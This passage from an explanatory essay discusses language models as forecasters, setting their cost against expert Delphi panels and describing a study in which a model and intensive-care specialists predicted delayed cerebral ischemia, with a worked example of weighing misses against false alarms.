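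The tournament also gives little help in choosing whose estimates of catastrophic risk to trust, because accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term dangers. The same caution applies to language models, even though the best systems now match superforecasters overall on ForecastBench.

Language models are cheaper than expert panels. Lorenz and Fritz note that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months and that its experts may charge hundreds of dollars an hour, while all the language-model runs they report cost about $530 in total. Many organisations can't afford a panel of experts, so their alternative to a model may be one employee's guess.

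When a model and experts judge the same cases, it matters which mistakes each makes. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive-care specialists at predicting a dangerous loss of blood flow after a brain bleed. Among patients who developed the complication, the model was less likely than the specialists to have rated the risk as low. But it gave low ratings less often across all patients, which led to more false alarms, and it was no better at distinguishing patients who would develop the complication from those who wouldn't.

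Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the factory owner, renting the barrier wastes $1 million in a year without a flood, while not renting it costs an extra $49 million in a year with one. Avoiding one miss is therefore worth up to 49 false alarms. If the threshold were 50%, avoiding a miss would be worth only one false alarm. The medical study weighed misses against false alarms in this way across a range of thresholds, and found that the model and the specialists were about equally useful at low to moderate thresholds.
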